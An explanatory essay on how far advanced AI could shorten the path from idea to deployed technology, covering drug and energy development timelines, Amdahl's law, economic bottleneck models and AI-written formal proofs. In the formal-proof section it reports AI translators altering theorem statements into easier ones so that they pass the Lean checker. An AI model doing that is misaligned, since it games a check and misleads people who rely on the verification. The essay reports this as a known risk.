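# Could Advanced AI Speed Up the Testing and Rollout of New Technologies?

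## What lies between an idea for a technology and its everyday use?

Technological development is the process that turns a proposal for a device, a material or a treatment into something people use every day. The idea is usually a small part of that process. Someone has to show that the technology works and does no unacceptable harm, a regulator may have to permit it, factories have to make it in quantity, and people have to want it. Solar power is one example. Physicists established the photovoltaic effect, in which light falling on a material produces a current, in the late 1870s. Bell Laboratories built a practical silicon cell in 1954. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) dates widespread use in Germany, an early market, to 2009.

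Artificial intelligence (AI) could generate ideas much faster without speeding up the steps that follow, and those steps would then limit how quickly new technologies come into use. A laboratory with ten times as many promising designs but the same number of test benches does not finish ten times as many products. Any estimate of how quickly advanced AI would change everyday life therefore depends on how much it could shorten the later steps, and on which of them would stay as slow as they are now.

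A *hypothetical technology* is a proposed technology that may be physically possible but that nobody has shown to work in practice. *Verification* means showing, by proof, simulation, experiment or trial, that a technology works and is safe enough to use. *Deployment* means producing, installing and rolling out a verified technology at scale. *Adoption* is a person's or organisation's decision to use the technology, and economists call the technology's spread through a society *diffusion*.

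### From feasibility to adoption

The first step is to establish whether the known laws of physics, chemistry and biology allow the technology. University scientists and company researchers investigate this with calculations and small experiments, but a favourable answer may lead nowhere for a long time. One example is atomically precise fabrication, a proposed method of manufacturing that would control the position of individual atoms. The engineer Eric Drexler, its best-known advocate, writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that in 2006 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed an analysis of it, endorsed the physical principles and called for a research programme. By his account, politics got in the way and people forgot the study. Drexler is not a neutral source, but the technology is still hypothetical twenty years later.

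A prototype has to show that one working example is possible. Gross and colleagues date an invention from this stage, when it is first tested in a laboratory. For solar power, that means the Bell cell of 1954. The next year, Bell Laboratories put a module of these cells outdoors in Georgia to power telephone lines.

Testing has to show whether a technology works repeatedly when people other than its inventors use it, and what harm it does. Engineers build demonstration plants, and drug companies run trials with doctors and volunteers. Where approval is required, an outside body must then accept the evidence. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines and also decides whether trials in humans may begin. Some products, such as a new kind of television, need no comparable approval.

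In production, a manufacturer has to show that a factory can make the product in quantity, at consistent quality and at a price buyers will pay. Often the manufacturer must invent the factory as well as the product. Adoption depends on the buyers, such as households for a telephone, utilities for a power station and health services for a drug. They may wait for reasons that have little to do with the technology. Gross and colleagues estimate that the car took 69 years to reach widespread use in the US, partly because incomes had to rise before most households could afford one.

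This order is a simplification. Gross and colleagues stress that research on a technology continues long after its first sale. Part of the drop in cost that attracts later buyers also comes from making and using the technology.

Drexler divides the work differently. In *The Platform* he uses the term "implementation capacity" for the ability to carry out the whole of it, and he splits the work into five stages:

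- Design generates and evaluates alternatives, beginning with loosely stated goals and ending with a specification and a preferred architecture.
- Development builds prototypes, tests them and refines them until they work fully.
- Production makes the physical product.
- Deployment covers distribution, integration and use. (Drexler's sense is narrower than the one above, since production has its own stage.)
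- Adaptation changes the system in the light of experience, and a large enough change sends the work back to design.

Drexler holds that AI can speed up all of these stages. Generative models would propose designs, automated workshops would build and test prototypes faster, and users would need less training because products could explain themselves in conversation. He notes that "AI can" is shorthand for what AI could eventually do. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he also expects AI to break many bottlenecks, the steps that limit the speed of the whole process when everything else gets faster. It would do so by splitting jobs into pieces that suit it, replacing entire processes, or going around organisations that will not change.

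The scheme is useful for finding tasks that AI might take over, but it is a weak argument about speed. Drexler gives no durations and includes no separate stage for the regulator's approval or the buyer's decision. The missing approval stage matters because a drug company cannot sell its drug in America without the FDA's approval.

### How long a drug takes

Drug development is unusually well documented. The table below takes its description of the stages from *Exploring regulatory flexibility to create novel incentives to optimize drug discovery* and the average durations for 2011–2020 from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. The figure for laboratory and animal work is rougher and comes from Medical Xpress (2020), which reported the median time from patent to first human trial for cancer drugs that the European regulator licensed between 2009 and 2016.

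| Stage | What it must establish | Participants | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | The compound acts on the disease, and its toxicity is tolerable | None | About 3 |
| Phase I | Preliminary safety, dosage and side effects | 20–80 | 2.3 |
| Phase II | Efficacy and safety, more fully | 100–300 | 3.6 |
| Phase III | Efficacy and side effects against existing treatments | Many more | 3.3 |
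| Regulatory review | The evidence as a whole justifies approval | None | 1.3 |

The last four rows add up to 10.5 years, which matches the average from the American industry association BIO (2021). The search for a biological target and a compound comes before this period. *Trained Immunity*, a guide to developing drugs that act on the immune system's memory, puts the full path at 10 to 15 years.

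The phases run one after another because of serial dependence, which means that one step must be finished before anyone can choose or begin the next. Early in phase II, doctors usually get their first evidence that the drug has a clinical effect in patients. Later in phase II they find the dose that works, and the company commits to phase III only after regulators have ratified that dose.

Other counts differ somewhat. In *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022) measured the time from first human trial to approval for 405 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020. The median was 8.3 years and barely changed over the decade, but individual times varied widely. The fastest drug, osimertinib for lung cancer, took 984 days, while some took over 20 years. Elexacaftor, for cystic fibrosis, took 1,043 days, although the same company's earlier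 drugs for the disease had each needed more than 2,000. Brown and colleagues attribute the faster development to experience and a clearer view of what the regulator would accept. They also found that drugs on the FDA's accelerated route, which approves drugs on earlier evidence of benefit, took about three years less after allowing for other factors.

There is little sign of a lasting improvement since. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026), from a company that sells data and trial services to drug makers, gives a median of 10 years for 2025. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the median was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024 before it returned to its 2022 peak in 2025. These figures are weak evidence about AI's effect, because a ten-year programme that ended in 2025 began around 2015, and today's AI systems can have affected only its final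 part.

Some of the time passes between trials. In 2025 the IQVIA Institute, the company's research arm, put these gaps at 17 months of a typical programme, down from 32 months in 2022. The 17 months are about a sixth of the 2024 total of 8.9 years. The institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) then recorded a rise of three months.

An approved drug still has to reach patients. For the cancer drugs that Medical Xpress covered, the average time from patent to availability in Britain's National Health Service was 14.0 years, up from 12.8 for drugs first licensed between 2000 and 2008. All these durations are for drugs that succeeded. BIO estimated that a drug entering phase I had a 7.9% chance of approval, so patients may wait through several failed programmes before one works.

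Companies have a motive to hurry. Brown and colleagues point to the market in FDA vouchers that shorten the target time for a review by 120 days. A voucher can sell for $100 million or more, which is nearly $1 million a day. Delays that have persisted despite that kind of incentive are probably not due to simple neglect.

### How long an energy technology takes

Gross and colleagues measured development time in the same way for 13 technologies, some for generating electricity and some for consumers. They counted the time from the first laboratory prototype until the number of units in use (or the installed capacity, for electricity) first reached 20% of its peak, or of the latest figure if the market was still growing. Six of the cases show the range of times.

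| Technology and market | Invention | Market introduction | Widespread use | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television (world) | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 |
| Lithium-ion battery for consumer goods (world) | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 27 |
| Nuclear power (France) | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
| Wind power (Denmark) | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 |
| Combined-cycle gas turbine (UK) | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 46 |
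| Grid-connected solar power (Germany) | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |

The median for all 13 technologies was 32 years. It was 43 years for the four ways of generating electricity and 27 for the nine consumer products. Products that replaced an existing one, and could use its infrastructure and sell to its customers, tended to spread faster than products that had to create a market.

The median time from invention to market introduction was 18 years, and the median time from market introduction to widespread use was also 18 years. By the start of the second period, the technology worked and someone was selling it, so an AI that shortened only invention and testing would not shorten the second period.

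A long delay before a technology is widely used may be poor evidence of technical difficulty, as the gas turbine shows. Manufacturers sold large units in Japan and France in 1970, but a European rule restricted the use of gas for power generation from 1975 to 1990. After the rule ended and Britain opened its electricity market to competition, widespread use took five years.

These figures deserve some caution because the sample is small and contains only successes. Many of the markets are still growing, so their real peak lies ahead and the true 20% mark comes later than the table shows. Gross and colleagues also include LED lighting, although they say it had not yet reached widespread use.

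Some researchers also dispute that energy technologies are slow to spread. Elektor's *How Long Will It Take?* summarises a paper by the energy scholar Benjamin Sovacool, who collected ten energy transitions that took between 1 and 16 years and together affected almost a billion people. His cases include air conditioners, flex-fuel cars and Dutch natural gas. Gross and colleagues cite critics who reply that most such cases involve technologies that substitute for older ones, were already used in other markets, or offer buyers an obvious benefit.

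Much of the disagreement is about when to start counting. French nuclear power is on both lists. Sovacool counts roughly a decade, when France built its reactors and switched to them. Gross and colleagues count 39 years because they start in 1941. Both can be right, and together they suggest that a determined state can deploy a finished technology quickly. Sovacool's cases are weaker evidence about a hypothetical technology, because none of its verification has been done.

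### Four sources of delay

The time between an idea and its everyday use includes several kinds of delay, and AI affects each differently. Some of that time is spent thinking, which includes choosing a target, designing a part, interpreting a result, or noticing that a known fact has a use. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of CRISPR in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Biologists had known about this component of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise that they could repurpose it to edit genes. If Amodei is right that cleverer or more numerous researchers would have seen this sooner, those years were mostly thinking time.

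Natural processes also take time. A cell culture may need days or weeks, an animal experiment months, and a study of long-term outcomes in people decades. A process's irreducible time is the part that no added intelligence can shorten, such as the time cells take to divide. Amodei adds that some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than people can today. Learning how those systems behave requires running experiments and waiting for the results.

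Waiting on people covers delays from the search for trial volunteers, regulatory queues, legal bans like the one on gas, and reluctant buyers. Amodei names nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as inventions that work but that regulation or misplaced fear has held back. Others would say that some of those fears were well placed, but the delay counts as waiting on people either way.

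The last stage is construction. Power stations, factories and scientific instruments take time to build, and utilities replace a power station only after decades of service. Slow construction can delay scientific knowledge as well as products. Amodei gives the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator.

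The published durations rarely separate these sources. The 3.3 years of phase III include finding patients, waiting for the drug to act and analysing the results, and each could shrink by a different amount. The boundaries between the sources can also shift. Amodei argues that constraints that are hard in the short run may soften later, for instance if AI helped to develop laboratory methods that replaced experiments on live animals. The time those experiments now spend waiting on natural processes would then become a problem that better thinking could solve.

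### The AI under discussion

The kind of AI determines how much of this it could remove. Amodei defines *powerful AI* as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and programming. It can do anything a person working at a computer can do, including ordering materials and directing experiments. It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification where an employee would. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment. Millions of copies run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and they can work separately or together. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

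In that essay, Amodei assumes rather than argues that such a system will arrive reasonably soon, and asks what would follow. The assumption alone does not settle the answer, since he rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little because data and society already set the limits. His definition of the system also allows that the physical world, or the software the copies work with, may respond too slowly for them to use their full speed.

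The systems of late 2026 come closest to the definition in mathematics and programming. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei reported in January 2026 that models were starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems and that some of the strongest engineers he knew had handed almost all their coding over to AI. He thought powerful AI might be one to two years away, or considerably further. Systems are further from the definition in long research projects, where people still choose the direction and step in when the work goes wrong.

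## If AI speeds up only some of the steps, how much faster is the whole?

Computer engineers have had a formula for this problem since the late 1960s. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl presented an argument about machines with many processors. Extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that can run side by side. The rest takes as long as before, so its share of the running time grows until it accounts for nearly all of it. Engineers now call this Amdahl's law and write the overall speed-up as

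S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that improves, and s is that part's old duration divided by its new one. The overall speedup, S, cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes. Suppose a job is half thinking and half waiting. Thinking ten times faster makes the whole job about 1.8 times faster. Even if the thinking took no time, the job would be only twice as fast.

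| Share of the time that speeds up | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI makes some steps many times faster, the share of the original time those steps took matters more than how much faster they get. If they took half the time, speeding them up 100 times instead of 10 raises the overall speed-up only from about 1.8 times to 2. If they are already 100 times faster, raising their share from 90% to 99% raises the overall speed-up from about 9 times to 50.

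The arithmetic applies to any process whose steps follow one another, not just to computing. But it requires knowing p, and for a new technology people usually have to guess it.

### A three-year research project

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, applied the same reasoning to research in biology and medicine. General-purpose AI is their term for systems, such as large language models, that can handle many different kinds of task. Their formula is

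Total research time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + non-compressible time

The last term is time that can't be shortened, such as the weeks a tumour takes to grow in a mouse. The formula is Amdahl's law written in months instead of shares of the total time, and it allows different speedup factors for different kinds of work.

Hebenstreit and colleagues split research into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the result. They class one task, carrying out the experiments, as physical and the other eight as cognitive. Their example is a hypothetical 36-month project, about as long as a PhD, with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work. Three of the physical months cannot be shortened. They assume that future AI working with little or no supervision would make cognitive work 100 times faster and physical work 25 times faster.

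If only the thinking speeds up, the 24 months of cognitive work shrink to about a week, but the project still takes 12.2 months, which is 2.9 times faster. If the physical work speeds up as well, the nine compressible months in the laboratory shrink to about eleven days and the whole project takes 3.6 months, a tenfold gain. The three months needed for biological processes then make up 83% of the total. With fast robots but no faster thinking, the project takes 27.4 months, which is only 1.3 times faster. AI at the level of current systems is assumed to double the speed of both kinds of work, which gives 19.5 months.

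The tenfold figure depends heavily on the assumption that three months are irreducible. Changing that number while keeping the factors of 100 and 25 gives very different answers.

| Irreducible months, out of 12 physical | Total months | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 50 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 6 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| 12 | 12.2 | 2.9 |

In the bottom row, the robots make no difference to the total, which is the same as when only the thinking speeds up. Three months is also a short time. One researcher whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted mentioned looking for an effect three months after an intervention. One such measurement would take the full three months, and a follow-up experiment that depended on its result would double that.

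Counting ethics approval and publication as "cognitive" tasks also assumes that AI can speed them up, although much of that time is spent waiting for other people. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on a paper in each round. Making these steps a hundred times faster would require journals and ethics committees to work differently, which a cleverer author cannot bring about alone. Eight researchers described real projects for the study, and these lasted 72 months on average, of which publication and ethics approval took about 16. If those 16 months stayed the same, the average project could become at most about four and a half times faster, even if everything else took no time.

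### Where the factors come from

The factors of 2, 25 and 100 come from a review by Hebenstreit and colleagues, who found 20 reported speed-ups in 16 publications from the five years to March 2025. Most were either below 3 or very high (above 10 for physical tasks and above 50 for cognitive ones). The researchers used the low cluster to estimate what current systems could do across research and the high cluster to estimate what future systems might do. They describe their choices within the high cluster as conservative.

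Many of the high values come from favourable comparisons:

- An AI system wrote Wikipedia-style articles in 8 minutes. The comparison was with the 10 to 40 hours that Wikipedia editors said they needed for an article.
- A protein-engineering project supplied three of the 20 values. The project itself took six months, against a usual 6 to 12. The other two values are its researchers' estimates of what better planning (3 to 6 times faster) or continuous operation (15 to 50 times) might have achieved.
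- The value of 100 for physical work is an anecdote about a PhD student who used an automated laboratory to replicate years of earlier work in a week. Replication is easier than discovery, because the student already knew which experiments were worth doing.

Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that rents out automated laboratories, claims two speedups based on its own data. It says that it produces publishable data 90 times faster, in 24 hours instead of three months, and that its customers' average time to publication falls by about half, from 1.96 years to one year. Both figures could be true, because generating the data is only part of the work of getting a paper published. The 90-fold speedup is therefore a poor guide to how much sooner the paper comes out.

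The lower estimates are better supported, but they are dated. They include results from controlled studies in which consultants worked 1.3 times faster with AI and professional writers worked 1.7 times faster. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than the ones in those studies, so a twofold speedup for cognitive work is probably now too low an estimate for some tasks.

The eight researchers had each led or coordinated a study published in a leading journal. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked them to imagine that very capable AI was available to everyone, including reviewers and ethics committees, and to judge whether the speedup factors of 100 and 25 were plausible for their own project. All seven who answered about experiment design thought the factor was too high, as did seven of eight for each of carrying out experiments and generating hypotheses. More of them accepted a hundredfold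 gain for paperwork. Six of eight thought it was plausible or too low for preparing a manuscript, and five of eight thought so for the publication process.

They also rated 12 possible limits on acceleration. The only one that all eight considered at least moderate was the scientific community's ability to assimilate new tools, which six called major or crucial. Opinion was split on biological and physical time limits, which three called crucial and one called insignificant. That split may simply reflect different projects, since a study of stored data involves little waiting. Eight people are too few to support firm conclusions, and they saw a summary of the published speed-ups before they answered, which may have biased their judgements upwards.

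### The same sum for a new drug

A typical successful drug spends about 3 years in laboratory and animal tests, 9.2 years in trials and 1.3 years in regulatory review, or 13.5 years in all. The table shows the new total if AI makes some of this work ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before.

| What becomes ten times faster | Total years | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 10.8 | 1.25 |
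| Those tests and the regulatory review | 9.6 | 1.4 |
| Tests, review and half of the time in trials | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Tests, review and 90% of the time in trials | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The top row can be compared with a real case mentioned by Hebenstreit and colleagues, in which a company used AI to find a drug for pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. The company reported going from discovery to a preclinical candidate, a compound ready for formal safety testing, in 18 months. This stage usually takes at least five to six years, so it became more than three times faster. Trials and review still take 10.5 years on average. With them included, the total falls from about 16 years to about 12, which is only 1.3 times faster. Even this may overstate the speedup, because the company was reporting on itself and the five to six years are a general figure, not the time a comparable project took.

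How much AI could speed up drug development depends mostly on how much of the 9.2 years in trials can't be shortened. Amodei thinks a drug could eventually take about a year from start to finish. That would require all the unavoidable waiting, from the first cell culture to the last patient's follow-up, to fit into less time than any single phase of trials takes on average today.

### Whether intelligence can get round the limits

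The calculations so far assume that the slow steps take a fixed amount of time. Amodei examines what makes them slow and whether they will stay slow. He uses the economic idea of marginal returns, the gain from one more unit of something. More pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes, and more intelligence does little for a project that is short of something else. He lists five factors that could limit the gains from more intelligence: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, constraints from humans, and physical laws. In biology, he thinks the data problem is mainly one of quality, because so few measurements isolate one effect from thousands of others. An AI that respected people would not simply override human constraints such as laws and habits. Physical laws prevent anything from travelling faster than light and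 set a minimum amount of energy for erasing a bit of information.

Amodei thinks all of these limits except the physical laws may loosen with time. An AI might invent an instrument that collects the missing data, or help create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. In terms of the formula, he expects AI to shrink the non-compressible term as well as the compressible one.

Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately did not count the replacement of experiments by simulations, or better selection of experiments so that fewer are needed, because such changes are hard to predict. Their tenfold figure is therefore for today's way of doing research, carried out faster. The experience of one of their eight researchers suggests that this omission matters. That researcher's project spent 12 months on experiments trying to optimise the wrong thing. Avoiding the mistake would have saved a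 year in the laboratory, even if the experiments themselves could not have been run faster. However, the researcher was unsure whether an AI with merely human judgement would have noticed it.

Amodei's evidence is mostly about discovery. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which he takes as a sign that progress is limited by skill rather than by the time experiments take. This is an informed impression from someone who has worked in the field, but he offers no count to support it. He also limits his estimate of the increase in the rate of such discoveries to tenfold or somewhat more, because researchers must iterate on experiments and hardware a certain number of times to learn what they can't deduce by logic alone.

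Some readers think even that is too cautious. One commenter in a LessWrong forum discussion of the essay asked how anybody could be confident that there was no way to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. This is a fair point about the long run, since nobody has shown that the limits are permanent, but it is weaker for the next few years. A way around a slow experiment is usually a new technology itself, which someone has to build and check against the old method before relying on it.

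### When the slowest task dominates

Economists ask a related question about output, which is how much faster knowledge would advance for the same research budget. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. If r is the output of each task, then

Rate of progress ∝ (average of r^θ)^(1/θ), with θ below zero

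The parameter θ (theta) sets the strength of the bottlenecks. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and one then becomes infinitely productive. If θ is 1, the formula is an ordinary average and progress grows without limit. If θ is −1, the formula is a harmonic mean and progress can at most double. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the gain shrinks to nothing because only the slowest task counts. Economists call tasks that depend on one another in this way complements.

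Jones points out that Amdahl's law is the case of his model where θ is −1, yet the two give different gains. About a third of research spending in the United States goes on things other than labour. If all of those became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times faster in his model, whereas Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1.5 when a third of the time is eliminated. His model gives more because once the non-labour tasks cost nothing, the laboratory can spend that third of its budget on the tasks that people still do. Those tasks then receive 1.5 times as much money, which multiplies the gain of 1.5 by another 1.5. This works when money can buy more of the slow task, for instance by hiring researchers, but money cannot make a mouse age faster. And if AI improves only half of the non-labour tasks, because the rest depend on things like microscopes and buildings, the gain in his model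 drops to 1.44.

The big gains in the model come when AI takes over work that people do now. With θ at −1, infinitely capable AI that took over a quarter of the human research tasks would make progress four times faster. If it took over 90% of them, progress would be 225 times faster. For a tenfold gain, AI has to take over at least about half of the human tasks, no matter how capable it is. If it takes over 60% of them, machines have to become about 100 times more productive for a tenfold gain, but at 80% a factor of about 10 is enough. Jones concludes that Amodei's country of geniuses would not speed up progress tenfold in any field where computers could not do at least half of the human work. He expects large gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the tasks are cognitive, and more modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

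All this depends on θ, and the evidence for its value is indirect. Jones relies on a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They estimated θ to be below zero in every field and about −1 in the median one, but the study compared people with different abilities, not machines. Jones also notes that a calculation that takes his computer a minute would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. His other example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which transformed one task in drug design without speeding up the whole process very much.

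These examples are good evidence that a very large gain on a narrow task can have little effect on the larger process. They are less informative about an AI that could do most of the tasks, which is a very different case in the model. In the talk *AI in Research & Development*, Jones (2026) compared research to walking down a corridor of closed doors. He said AI may be very good at choosing which door to open, but opening it is often only the beginning of the research.

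Jones also describes a "double bottleneck". How much people in general benefit from faster progress in one field depends on progress in others, so the slower fields limit the overall gain a second time. For example, someone cured of cancer can still die of heart disease. Jones still considers modest gains important. If AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's.

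### Shorter projects and more projects

"Faster" can mean that each project takes less time (lower latency) or that more projects finish each year (higher throughput). A company that starts ten times as many drug programmes will eventually have ten times as many drugs, but if each programme still takes ten years, the first extra drug won't arrive for ten years.

Published speed-ups often mix finishing each experiment sooner with finishing more experiments in the same time. Hebenstreit and colleagues collected speed-ups for physical tasks, including one from a robot chemist that ran 688 experiments in 8 days, handling 16 samples at a time. A person would have needed about half a day for each experiment, so the reported speed-up is about 40. But 688 experiments in batches of 16 make 43 batches, and if these ran one after another, each took about four and a half hours, which is hardly shorter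 than the half day a person needs. The robot was faster overall because it handled many samples together and worked through the night. A chemist who wants to screen 688 mixtures would benefit from that speed-up, but one who has to see each result before choosing the next mixture would lose most of it.

The computer scientist John Gustafson made a similar point about Amdahl's law in 1988. People who get a bigger computer usually give it a bigger problem instead of running the old one faster. Suppose a machine with 100 processors spends 10% of its running time on work that only one processor can do. In the same time, it gets through about 90 times as much work as a single processor would. If that work instead takes 10% of the original job's time on a single processor, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of only about 9. Both figures are correct, but Gustafson's measures throughput rather than the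 time needed to finish a fixed job.

Amodei is optimistic largely because he thinks that many of the great discoveries in biology, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so a large number of AI researchers could pursue them at once. He is therefore open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, because a single year leaves too little time for experiments that have to follow one another.

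Running more projects at once can also bring a particular result sooner when the delay comes from trying one candidate after another. BIO estimates that a drug entering trials has a 7.9% chance of approval, so on average about 13 candidates enter trials for each one that succeeds. Testing them one at a time could take many decades. If 30 entered trials together and their chances were independent, there would be a 92% chance of at least one success in the time a single programme takes. In practice, the chances are rarely independent. For example, 30 drugs that act on the same target will probably all fail if the target is wrong.

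Extra projects need resources too. Thirty sets of trials need thirty sets of patients, and too few people may have the disease. Economic models generally predict that more researchers mean more growth, but the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that the world has already added a great many researchers. The group expects people to keep facing barriers when they try to put new ideas into practice, whether the ideas come from humans or machines.

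## What can an AI confirm by proof or simulation alone?

A computer can settle some claims without a laboratory, a volunteer or a factory. It can check a mathematical proof, time a program or calculate how far a wing bends, and an AI can run such checks itself at any hour. Nearly all the time it takes to settle these claims could be cut. Formal proof is the most conclusive check, and it takes little effort once somebody has written the proof in the right form. A program's test score takes about as little effort to get but is weaker evidence. A simulation shows only how a model behaves, so someone has to find out separately how well the model matches the world.

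### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians usually accept a theorem after other mathematicians have read its proof. Reading a long proof can take years, and readers miss errors. A formal proof is written in a language so strict that a program can check every step. The main language in recent AI work is Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify software, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

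The user first states the theorem in Lean, using definitions from a shared library called Mathlib. A person or an AI then writes a proof. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small piece of code called the kernel checks that each one follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the whole proof. A finished proof must not contain extra axioms or the word "sorry", which authors can use to mark a gap while they work.

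Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whether a professor or a language model wrote it. An AI can propose a proof, read the error message if it fails, and try again as often as needed without waiting for a person. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and two versions are unlikely to have the same bug.

Until recently, the slow part of checking a proof by computer was translating it into Lean. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 13 million lines long, which a swarm of its agents had written in 11 days. By 9 November, the company said the same job took 30 hours, nearly nine times faster. The start-up Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a result whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages. It found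 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor by its own account.

Lean's kernel can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, because it cannot check whether the statement is the theorem its author had in mind. Small conventions can change a statement's meaning. In Mathlib, for example, any number divided by zero equals zero, so a formula may hold or fail at a point where its author assumed it was undefined.

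Even careful people often make such mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated the main statements of 50 papers by hand and reviewed the translations. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In another seven cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

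Automatic translation adds another risk, because a system that has trouble proving a statement can change it into one that is easier to prove. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes an AI system that translated 20 research papers. All 20 translations passed Lean with no gaps, but four experts who compared them with the originals found 21 unfaithful statements across seven of the papers. Someone therefore still has to read the statements and definitions, although this is far less work than reading the proofs.

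### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (Free Press Journal) reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems and that most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%.

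Only some of the results came with a formal proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) gives the repository's own figure of roughly 42% of the main results, while Quanta Magazine reports about a third. For the rest, readers have only the written argument.

A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the 722, but that figure includes only problems noticed almost at once, so it is a poor guide to how many errors remain.

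Outside checking has been slow since then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is worried about the proofs that have not been formalised, which are the majority. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a specialist in formal proof, went through thirty manuscripts in number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal proof.

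Errors could also spread, because some of the manuscripts build on others. One of them claims to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that the proof relies on two other results from the same release, neither of which anyone had confirmed. When an AI produces results faster than anyone verifies them, many results can soon depend on an earlier one that is wrong.

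The formalised results are better, though their quality varies. One proof in the release shows that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zero with a real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so a specialist can quickly check that it expresses the intended theorem. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) describes a less faithful formalisation, in which the manuscript's theorem requires a two-dimensional object but the Lean version omits that requirement. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its documentation.

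AI systems can also review papers written in ordinary language, though with less certainty. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a tool called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision. In a separate case, OSVerify found an error in a draft after twelve rounds of checks by leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI had found none. Favourable reviews from AI models are some evidence that a paper is correct, but even twelve of them can miss the same error.

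### When the formal proof and the paper differ

OpenAI had announced its best-known result a month earlier. The company claimed that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, a smooth flow can break down in finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the model found the solution in about 88 hours, and that formalising and verifying it then took another 17.

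*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written proof with the Lean code and finds that they do not match. For instance, one lemma in the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. The Lean version is therefore weaker, and it reaches its bound by a different calculation.

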